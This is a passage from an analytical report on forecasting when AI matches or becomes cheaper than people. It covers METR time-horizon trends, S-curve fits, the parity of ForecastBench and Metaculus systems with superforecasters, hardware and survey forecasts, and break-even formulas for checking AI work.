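The measure fails when models can do nearly all the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the expanded suite was nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours,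 but with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR switched to its January task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. METR also switched to a new harness, the software that runs the models on the tasks, but this accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old one to 6.0 with the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

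### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new version on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

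A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means that horizons grow about tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, a doubling every seven months, implied a little over threefold. The comparison depends mostly on the starting year, so it doesn't show that progress has just sped up. METR's January figures were doubling times of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new estimate falls between the last two.

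The level also roughly fits the earlier trend. If a work week is 40 hours, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to Astra's 40 in September means doubling about every four months. This check is rough because the two numbers come from different suites and the first is very uncertain.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines how METR's analysis treats human times for tasks this long. The analysis averages only the times of people who succeeded, uses a rule-of-thumb estimate where nobody did, and treats the result as exact. Including the uncertainty in these times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

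If the human times are all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the line up without changing its slope, and at 3.6 months per doubling, that shift equals a little over four months of progress.

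If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the trend would probably look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The models did worse on the update's other tests. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked them to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Newsroom America attributes the contrast with coding to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the answer, and less well when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models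 fell short.

Designing an evaluation and scoring an argument are only two kinds of judgement, and METR's staff judge by their own idea of a good evaluation. Still, an employer could not use the work-week figure to predict when AI will overtake its research managers, because most of their work resembles the tasks where the models fell short.

### Why steady progress can look explosive

The index and the time horizon look like rival accounts of AI progress, one straight and the other shooting upwards. They mostly agree. When Ho and colleagues compared the two for models that had both, a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation. Their conversion is

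horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies it to an imaginary series of models that starts at GPT-4's level and gains 0.55 units every year. The benchmark is imaginary too, with a difficulty of 2.70 and an α of 4.

| Year | Index | Benchmark score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1% | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 10% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 90% | 28 hours |
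| 4 | 3.80 | 99% | 210 hours |

The index rises by the same amount each year. The benchmark crawls, leaps for two years and crawls again, so someone watching it would report a breakthrough and then a wall. The horizon gains 25 minutes in the first year and 182 hours in the fourth. All of this is one steady process. (Ho and colleagues give the matching doubling time as about five months in their text, but their formula gives four.)

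The claim that "AI is accelerating" therefore needs a scale. Any exponential always accelerates on a chart of hours, but acceleration on a chart of doublings, or on the index, means that the line bends upwards, which is a much stronger claim. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an estimate by METR that makes the stronger claim. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index.

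Even the stronger claim depends on choices about the scale. An index unit represents the same amount of progress everywhere only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If they don't, the index can still rank the models correctly while overstating progress in some parts of the scale and understating it in others. Test designers also tend to write benchmarks that separate current models, so a change in the benchmarks can bend the trend line. The index and the horizon could both bend for that reason, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

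Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this kind of unevenness in METR's data. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, they got harder at a steady rate. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

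On METR's January suite, horizons rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. They then reached 214 minutes with GPT-5 that August, doubling about every 90 days. If Fithian is right, most of the first increase was in a range where gains are easy, and the second was not. Underlying progress would then have sped up even though the doubling time stayed roughly constant. I would treat that only as a possibility to test, because the margins of error on each model are so wide.

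OpenAI has proposed another scale, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. Ho and colleagues' scale puts GPT-5 more than one unit above GPT-4, or about two years of progress at the usual rate. The two scales differ because perplexity covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and most of OpenAI's gains in those years came later in training. OpenAI's graph shows rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards, though the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

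Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### One exponential or several S-curves

An exponential and the first half of an S-curve are hard to tell apart. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are as consistent with growth that is about to level off as with growth that continues. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 most advanced models in METR's data, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, was 6 June 2025. On this curve, progress had been slowing for eight months when they published.

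The S-curve fits much better by Ge and colleagues' measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. This difference is less decisive than it looks because they measured the error in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons determine almost all of it, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues say that the two fits are not directly comparable.

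They gave a date only for the inflection, but we can estimate where their single curve levels off. This kind of S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on METR's original suite, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. The single S-curve proved wrong within months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on that suite was 289 minutes, though with a wide margin. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, at 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling, and Astra's work week is about twelve times the ceiling.

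Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying model. "Reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning became the main source of improvement just as gains from the base were running out, and the two curves together looked like one exponential.

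After its inflection, the reasoning part can increase the horizon by less than a factor of two. The base part passed its own inflection long ago and should have little left to add. At METR's current rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so growth should have been visibly running out by late September 2026. The November results show no sign of that. A few months of results on a new set of tasks is a weak test, but this version hasn't predicted well so far either.

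Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one does. Doubling times should therefore lengthen before a plateau, and forecasters can watch for this. METR's doubling times have instead shortened, from seven months over the whole period to between three and four and a half months for recent models. If S-curves are the right description at all, new ones must have arrived faster than old ones flattened.

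If progress comes from a series of inventions, each with limited potential, then an exponential forecast assumes that new ones will keep arriving on time. Ge and colleagues call that plausible because breakthroughs have been common for a decade, but nothing guarantees it. Existing data cannot show in advance whether they will, because the data contain no evidence of inventions that have not happened yet.

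### Horizons on real work

The sharpest criticism of time horizons is that they are too long. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs on their own staff's work. He estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He says the gap is growing.

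Google's chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. The top two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The bottom two come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, with each group placed at the geometric mean of the endpoints of its time range.

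| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's adjusted one, although it comes from extrapolating a two-point curve far below the shortest task in either group. His claim about slow growth also holds up, since the 80% horizon has hardly changed in seven months. But the 50% horizon has more than doubled in that time, and its doubling time of about five months is only slightly longer than METR's. Results on real work can therefore support a forecast of near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

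The gap in level is still there at 50%, where a 40-hour work week is about 18 times 2.2 hours. Part of the gap comes from the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. A computer could score them all, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few penalized mistakes. The list explains why the levels differ. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because success on OpenAI's real tasks rose over the same months as METR's horizons.

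Another part of the gap comes from how well people know the problem. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the problem, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. Naam accepts this and says that forecasters had estimated the effect at up to tenfold. A tenfold effect would leave less than a factor of two to explain if the gap were 18-fold, but more than a factor of three with his 33-fold gap.

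His benchmark figures are also somewhat uncertain, because he estimated them from scores on Epoch's index rather than taking them from METR's tests of these models. He used a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model's true horizon is one doubling shorter than the rule implies, the gap halves. At OpenAI, a task counts as a success only if the agent finishes it alone, so a task that needed one correction from a researcher counts as a failure even if the agent saved her most of a day.

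A work-week horizon is still not a reliable forecast for a particular job, because success rates vary by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from the same data, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

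These differences may also be why the 80% horizon is stuck. Suppose agents succeed only 25% of the time at a quarter of a team's tasks, however short those tasks are. Even if the agents never failed at the other tasks, they would succeed at only 81% overall. The team's 80% horizon would stay very short until agents got better at that one kind of task, even as they took over most of the other work.

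## Calculating a crossover date, and how earlier forecasts turned out

When AI performance follows a straight line, the wait for a crossover is the remaining gap divided by the yearly gain, as in the earlier example with human lines on a capabilities index. If the current score is a, the yearly gain is b and the human level is h, the wait in years is

t = (h − a) / b

Time horizons grow by doubling instead, and for any quantity with a doubling time T, the wait is

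t = T × log₂(target / current)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 5 to 40 takes three, because 40 is 5 × 2³. The arithmetic is exact, so the date will be wrong only if an input is wrong or the trend doesn't last.

### How errors affect the date

An error in the human score shifts the crossover date further when progress is slow, and an equal error in the model's score shifts it just as far. The table is for a model that trails people by 20 points on a test. In the last column, the forecaster knows the yearly gain only to within 4 points.

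| Gain per year | Crossover | Effect of a 5-point error in the human score | Crossover if the gain is off by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 1.25 years | 4 months | 1 to 1.7 years |
| 8 points | 2.5 years | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 5 years |
| 4 points | 5 years | 15 months | 2.5 years to never |

With a gain of 4 points a year, the same data are consistent with a crossover in 2.5 years or none at all, so the date is nearly useless even though the forecaster knows today's gap exactly. The ranges also extend further on the late side. At 8 points a year, the crossover could come ten months earlier or thirty months later than forecast. A forecaster who reports an equal margin on both sides has probably ignored the error in the slope.

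The formula also assumes that human performance stays constant. If people improve too, b has to be AI's rate of improvement minus theirs. If AI gains 16 points a year and people gain 4, the gap closes by 12 points a year, and the time to crossover increases from 15 months to 20.

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, an error in its starting value shifts every crossover date by the same amount. For example, if the true value is half the measured one, the quantity needs one more doubling to reach any target. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates of distant targets more, because the error adds up with each doubling.

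### A work-month and a work-year

The first two rows of the table start from a time horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, in September 2026. The press reported that figure after Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results. The other two rows start from a more cautious 16 hours, for a forecaster who doubts the new tasks. The two doubling times are the latest estimate and METR's original one.

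| Start | Target | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 16 hours | Work-month | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours | Work-year | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

Starting from 40 hours, models would reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028 at the faster doubling time. The slower doubling time delays the work-month by seven months, to November 2027, and the work-year by nineteen months, to December 2029.

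ErnestScribbler considered an error in METR's human times equal to a little over four months of progress, which is more than half the wait for the work-month. A 10% error in the doubling time, larger than any version of that analysis produced, would move the work-month date by only three weeks and the work-year date by two months. Better human timings can't settle whether to use a doubling time of 3.6 or seven months, because that choice depends on which years the forecaster thinks the future will resemble.

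In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that influential forecasts have AI doing tasks in 2027 that would take people years. Plain extrapolation doesn't predict this. To reach even one work-year by the end of 2027, models would have to double their horizon every 2.8 months. A forecaster can get almost the same result by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which cuts the time needed to reach one work-year from 20 months to about 16. Such a speedup would be hard to detect or rule out from a few noisy data points.

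The choice of tasks affects the crossover date more than any of the factors above. The fit to OpenAI's own research work in the previous section gave a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a work-month after 6.2 more doublings, in May 2029, about two years later than on METR's tasks.

### ForecastBench, a forecast that can be checked

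Few crossover forecasts come with a method, an interval and a date close enough to check. One of the best is about forecasting itself. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the probabilities that language models give for future events with those given by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates the other half from databases, including questions such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month.

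ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because people and models answered different questions, the benchmark adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models had improved by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper offered this as evidence in a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years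 to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

Using the formula with GPT-4.5's own score gives an earlier date. Closing a gap of 0.020 at 0.016 a year takes 1.25 years, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so parity would fall in May 2026. The published date implies a trend line at about 0.109 in February 2025, which means GPT-4.5 was well ahead of the trend. Its lead was suspect because the model could see market prices for half the questions, its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. A forecast that starts from the current record holder's score includes the effect of any such luck or shortcut.

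Bastani and colleagues projected parity on market questions in March 2026 and on database questions in June 2026, but overall parity only in November, eight months after the market date. Because the overall score is the average of the two, the overall date would have to fall between March and June if all three trend lines described the same models. Different models probably set the records on each type of question.

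The following January, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, kept the November date and narrowed the interval slightly, to between January 2026 and November 2027. The best systems scored 0.102 and trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, which puts the human score at about 0.085. That score had worsened by 0.004 since October, although the superforecasters had made no new forecasts since 2024. The change came from differences in the set of scored questions and the difficulty adjustment, and it was as large as the improvement AI makes in three months.

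### How the forecast turned out

AI systems matched superforecasters on database questions in May 2026, and a system from the start-up Cassi AI passed them on market questions on 29 June. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity overall, four months before the projected date and well inside the forecast interval.

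"Parity" here means the test found no clear difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that there isn't one, particularly when the human score on market questions comes from only 57 questions with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

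By 11 August, the leaderboard gave Cassi's system 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters 75.6. These scores use a newer scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Scores on this scale can produce misleading trend lines. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. Comparing those scores with August's would suggest that AI barely improved while people suddenly got worse.

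Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what had happened from the benchmark's code. The published score for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(s + C))

Here, s is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool. For the superforecasters, s had stayed at −0.0173 since July 2024. Their published score fell because C rose by 37% between April and August, as harder questions entered the pool.

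Undoing the formula shows that the best system's s went from about +0.002 in April to −0.022 in August. That improvement of roughly 0.024 in four months was much faster than the 0.015 a year that the October forecast had assumed on market questions. The forecast date was about right, but AI did not improve at the steady rate the forecast had assumed.

Part of the reason is that the entries changed. The October results came from models with simple instructions and no access to news. Outside teams then entered systems that searched the web, combined several models and checked their answers against the market. That last step alone improved one Cassi system's score by nearly 0.01, more than half a year's progress on the old trend. The exact date of the crossing also depends partly on ForecastBench's 50-day wait before listing a new entry. Cassi's winning system is labelled 10 May, exactly 50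 days before 29 June.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the human baseline is serious. That baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and a randomised trial found that teams do better than individuals. The benchmark uses the median of the 39 answers, which captures some of the benefit of pooling but none of the benefit of discussion. A company choosing between an AI system and a working team of superforecasters still lacks the comparison it needs. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

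Good Judgment also asks whether the best systems forecast or merely repeat the market. Dominus calculated that someone who copied the price shown with each question would have scored 70.9 in August. Superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 4.7 points higher, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher. But of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price, and none clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own simple models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5, barely better than guessing, when they didn't.

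The crossover applies more or less as stated to questions that already have a market. It may not apply to a question such as whether a particular supplier will fail, because there is no market price to start from. Parity also doesn't automatically extend to conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it did significantly worse on conditional ones in a test about a year earlier. It also says that researchers in the field think top superforecasters are still ahead on conditional questions.

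### The same race at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a separate comparison that doesn't rely on an old human baseline, because its professional forecasters compete every season. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its community of users by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of professionals, where a score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

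| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to say who was better (p = 0.935), so the bots drew roughly level about a year before the projected date. But the first four rows were too few and too noisy to show even the direction of the trend. A forecaster with only those rows would have seen the bots falling behind by about 3.5 points a quarter. With that slope, the formula gives a date in the past, which means there is no future crossover.

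The result also depends on which bots count as "AI". A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Wilson found no significant change in the bot team's score between spring and summer.

An AI won a different contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That doesn't settle whether AI passed the Metaculus community by April, because the community forecast pools many people's answers, and beating every individual entrant in one season isn't the same as beating the pool.

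### Editing time in translation

Translated, an Italian translation company, measures how long professional translators spend correcting machine translations in their paid work. In 2022 it reported that this time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Its human standard was 1 second per word, roughly what a top translator needs to correct another top translator's work.

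Those rounded figures give a slope of 0.21 seconds a year and a remaining gap of 1 second, so the lines meet 4.7 years later, in 2027. If good human translations need 1.2 seconds of correction, the crossover comes eleven months sooner.

This measure has an advantage over most benchmarks because the same kind of person does the same job on both human and machine drafts. But a straight line describes the last part of the trend poorly. An editor has to read each sentence even when it contains no mistakes, so editing time can't keep falling at the same rate and will probably level off as translations approach the human standard. Better editing software or less careful editors would also shorten editing time, even if the translations didn't improve.

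### Forecasts from computer hardware

When AI could do little that compared with human work, forecasters compared computers with brains instead. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec used computer-vision programs to estimate the computing power needed to do the work of the retina, then scaled that up to the whole brain. He got about 100 trillion instructions a second and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

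The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. Their hardware crossover dates are nearly seven years apart if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, and ten years apart if it doubles every eighteen months.

Moravec's hardware date held up well. A graphics card that cost about $1,600 in 2022 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. But the card alone could not do a person's job. His crossover was between two amounts of computing power, and he also had to assume that capable software would follow soon after.

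Ajeya Cotra tried to fill that gap in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and then when someone could afford to do it. Her estimates of the computation needed ranged from what a person's brain does as they grow up, about 10²⁴ operations, to what all animal brains did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹, which is 56 doublings more. She weighted the possibilities and got a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

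Cotra's method accounts for software more explicitly than Moravec's, but it has the same weakness as all hardware forecasts. No test can measure how many operations a brain needs, so the human level is itself a theoretical estimate. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and measuring the doubling time to the nearest week wouldn't correct the error.

### Asking people instead

Another way to get a crossover date is to ask people for one instead of extending a trend line. The two methods can be compared directly on ForecastBench, because the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others when the crossover would happen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the February 2026 result. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster standard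 by 2028, and superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI progress in forecasting.

Extrapolation had already put parity in November 2026, much closer to the result announced in July. The comparison is imperfect because parity is easier to reach than a win, and a clear AI win may not come until 2028. This is also a single case, with a small gap and a trend whose slope could be extrapolated. Still, expert forecasters were slow to accept a published extrapolation about their own job.

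Asking AI experts instead might not have produced better forecasts. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on long-term risks, including those from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so it is only a rough guide to how well either group dates AI crossovers.

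The wording of a question can affect a forecast far more than who answers it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares results for two versions of human-level AI from AI Impacts' large surveys of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, and 2116 for when all labour could be automated.

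A job consists of tasks, so machines that were better than people at every task could do every job. The survey's dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to deploy the machines. (Language models drafted most of their report, and people checked it.) That explanation doesn't fit the survey, because its instructions in both cases were to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, "every task" makes people think of the kind of task already used in AI tests, while "every job" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers.

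Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question changes the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens within a given number of years. Forecasts also change quickly. The median date was 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for jobs than in the survey a year before. Either AI researchers learned a great deal in that year, or their earlier answers contained little information about such distant dates. On Metaculus, where forecasters stake their reputations on questions that define general AI in detail, estimates went from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions that include robotics.

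Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a range of dates and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Such an event is more useful to a ministry than a survey median, but it must be worded just as carefully. If "several weeks" means two work weeks, or 80 hours, METR's trend reaches it at the end of December 2026. The trend in OpenAI's own research work reaches it in December 2028.

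## Working out when AI becomes cheaper than a person for a task

An employer deciding when to switch a task from her staff to AI needs to know the cost crossover, the point at which using AI costs less than having a person do the task, including the cost of paying someone to check the AI's work and redo what it gets wrong. This can come well before or well after AI performs as well as people, so knowing when AI will match her staff isn't enough to tell her when to switch.

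Suppose an attempt by AI costs c, checking it costs v, and the output passes with probability p. If it fails, a person who costs h does the task from scratch. The average cost is then

c + v + (1 − p)h

A person working alone costs h, so AI is cheaper when

p > (c + v) / h

If the person costs $100, the AI attempt $2 and the check $30, trying AI first saves money if it succeeds more than 32% of the time. If the check costs $60, it must succeed more than 62% of the time, and at $98 even a perfect AI saves nothing. The price of the AI hardly matters here, since making it free would lower the first threshold only from 32% to 30%.

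The employer could also run the AI again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of passing, she needs 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of (c + v)/p. This is less than h when c + v < ph, the same condition as before. In practice, a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retrying saves less than this formula implies.

OpenAI tested a similar arrangement on real professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In blind comparisons on 220 of them, professionals rated the best model's output as good as or better than an expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. But Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, points out in the preprint *Counting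 the Bandages* that GDPval's own figure for GPT-5 is a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes the failures.

Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times, so reviewing takes about 28% as long as doing the task. The formulas above reproduce both ends of OpenAI's range if GPT-5's output passes 38.5% of the time. One attempt followed by a redo gives a speedup of 1.12 times, and retrying until something passes gives 1.39. GPT-5 therefore exceeded the 28% pass rate needed to break even while its work still lost to the experts' more than half the time, so the cost crossover came before the performance crossover on these tasks.

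### Errors that checking misses

So far the check has caught every failure. Suppose that it catches only a share s of them, and that each one it misses costs L later. The average cost of using AI becomes

c + v + (1 − p)[sh + (1 − s)L]

and AI is cheaper than a person when

p > 1 − (h − c − v) / [sh + (1 − s)L]

The table keeps the earlier prices and assumes that checking catches 90% of failures.

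| Cost of a missed error | Bar with a $30 check | Bar with a $60 check |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 32% | 62% |
| $1,000 | 64% | 80% |
| $10,000 | 94% | 97% |
| $100,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These bars are too strict if people also make costly errors. If 5% of a person's tasks contain a $10,000 error, each task costs $600 on average, with $100 in pay and $500 in expected damage. Replacing h with $600 lowers the bar for the $30 check from 94% to 63%. The human error rate can therefore shift the cost crossover as much as several years of AI progress would.

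Often nobody knows how long a missed error takes to fix. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even time by dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours. A manager may not know the exact time but can usually say whether it is more or less than that.

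Checking also takes less time as AI improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes of trouble. A sensible reviewer therefore keeps checking until the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%, whether the AI started with errors in 30% of its drafts or in 3%. A better model then mostly saves checking time, and the finished work doesn't get more accurate until the model's own error rate falls below 0.85%. Showing that it has fallen that far takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error.

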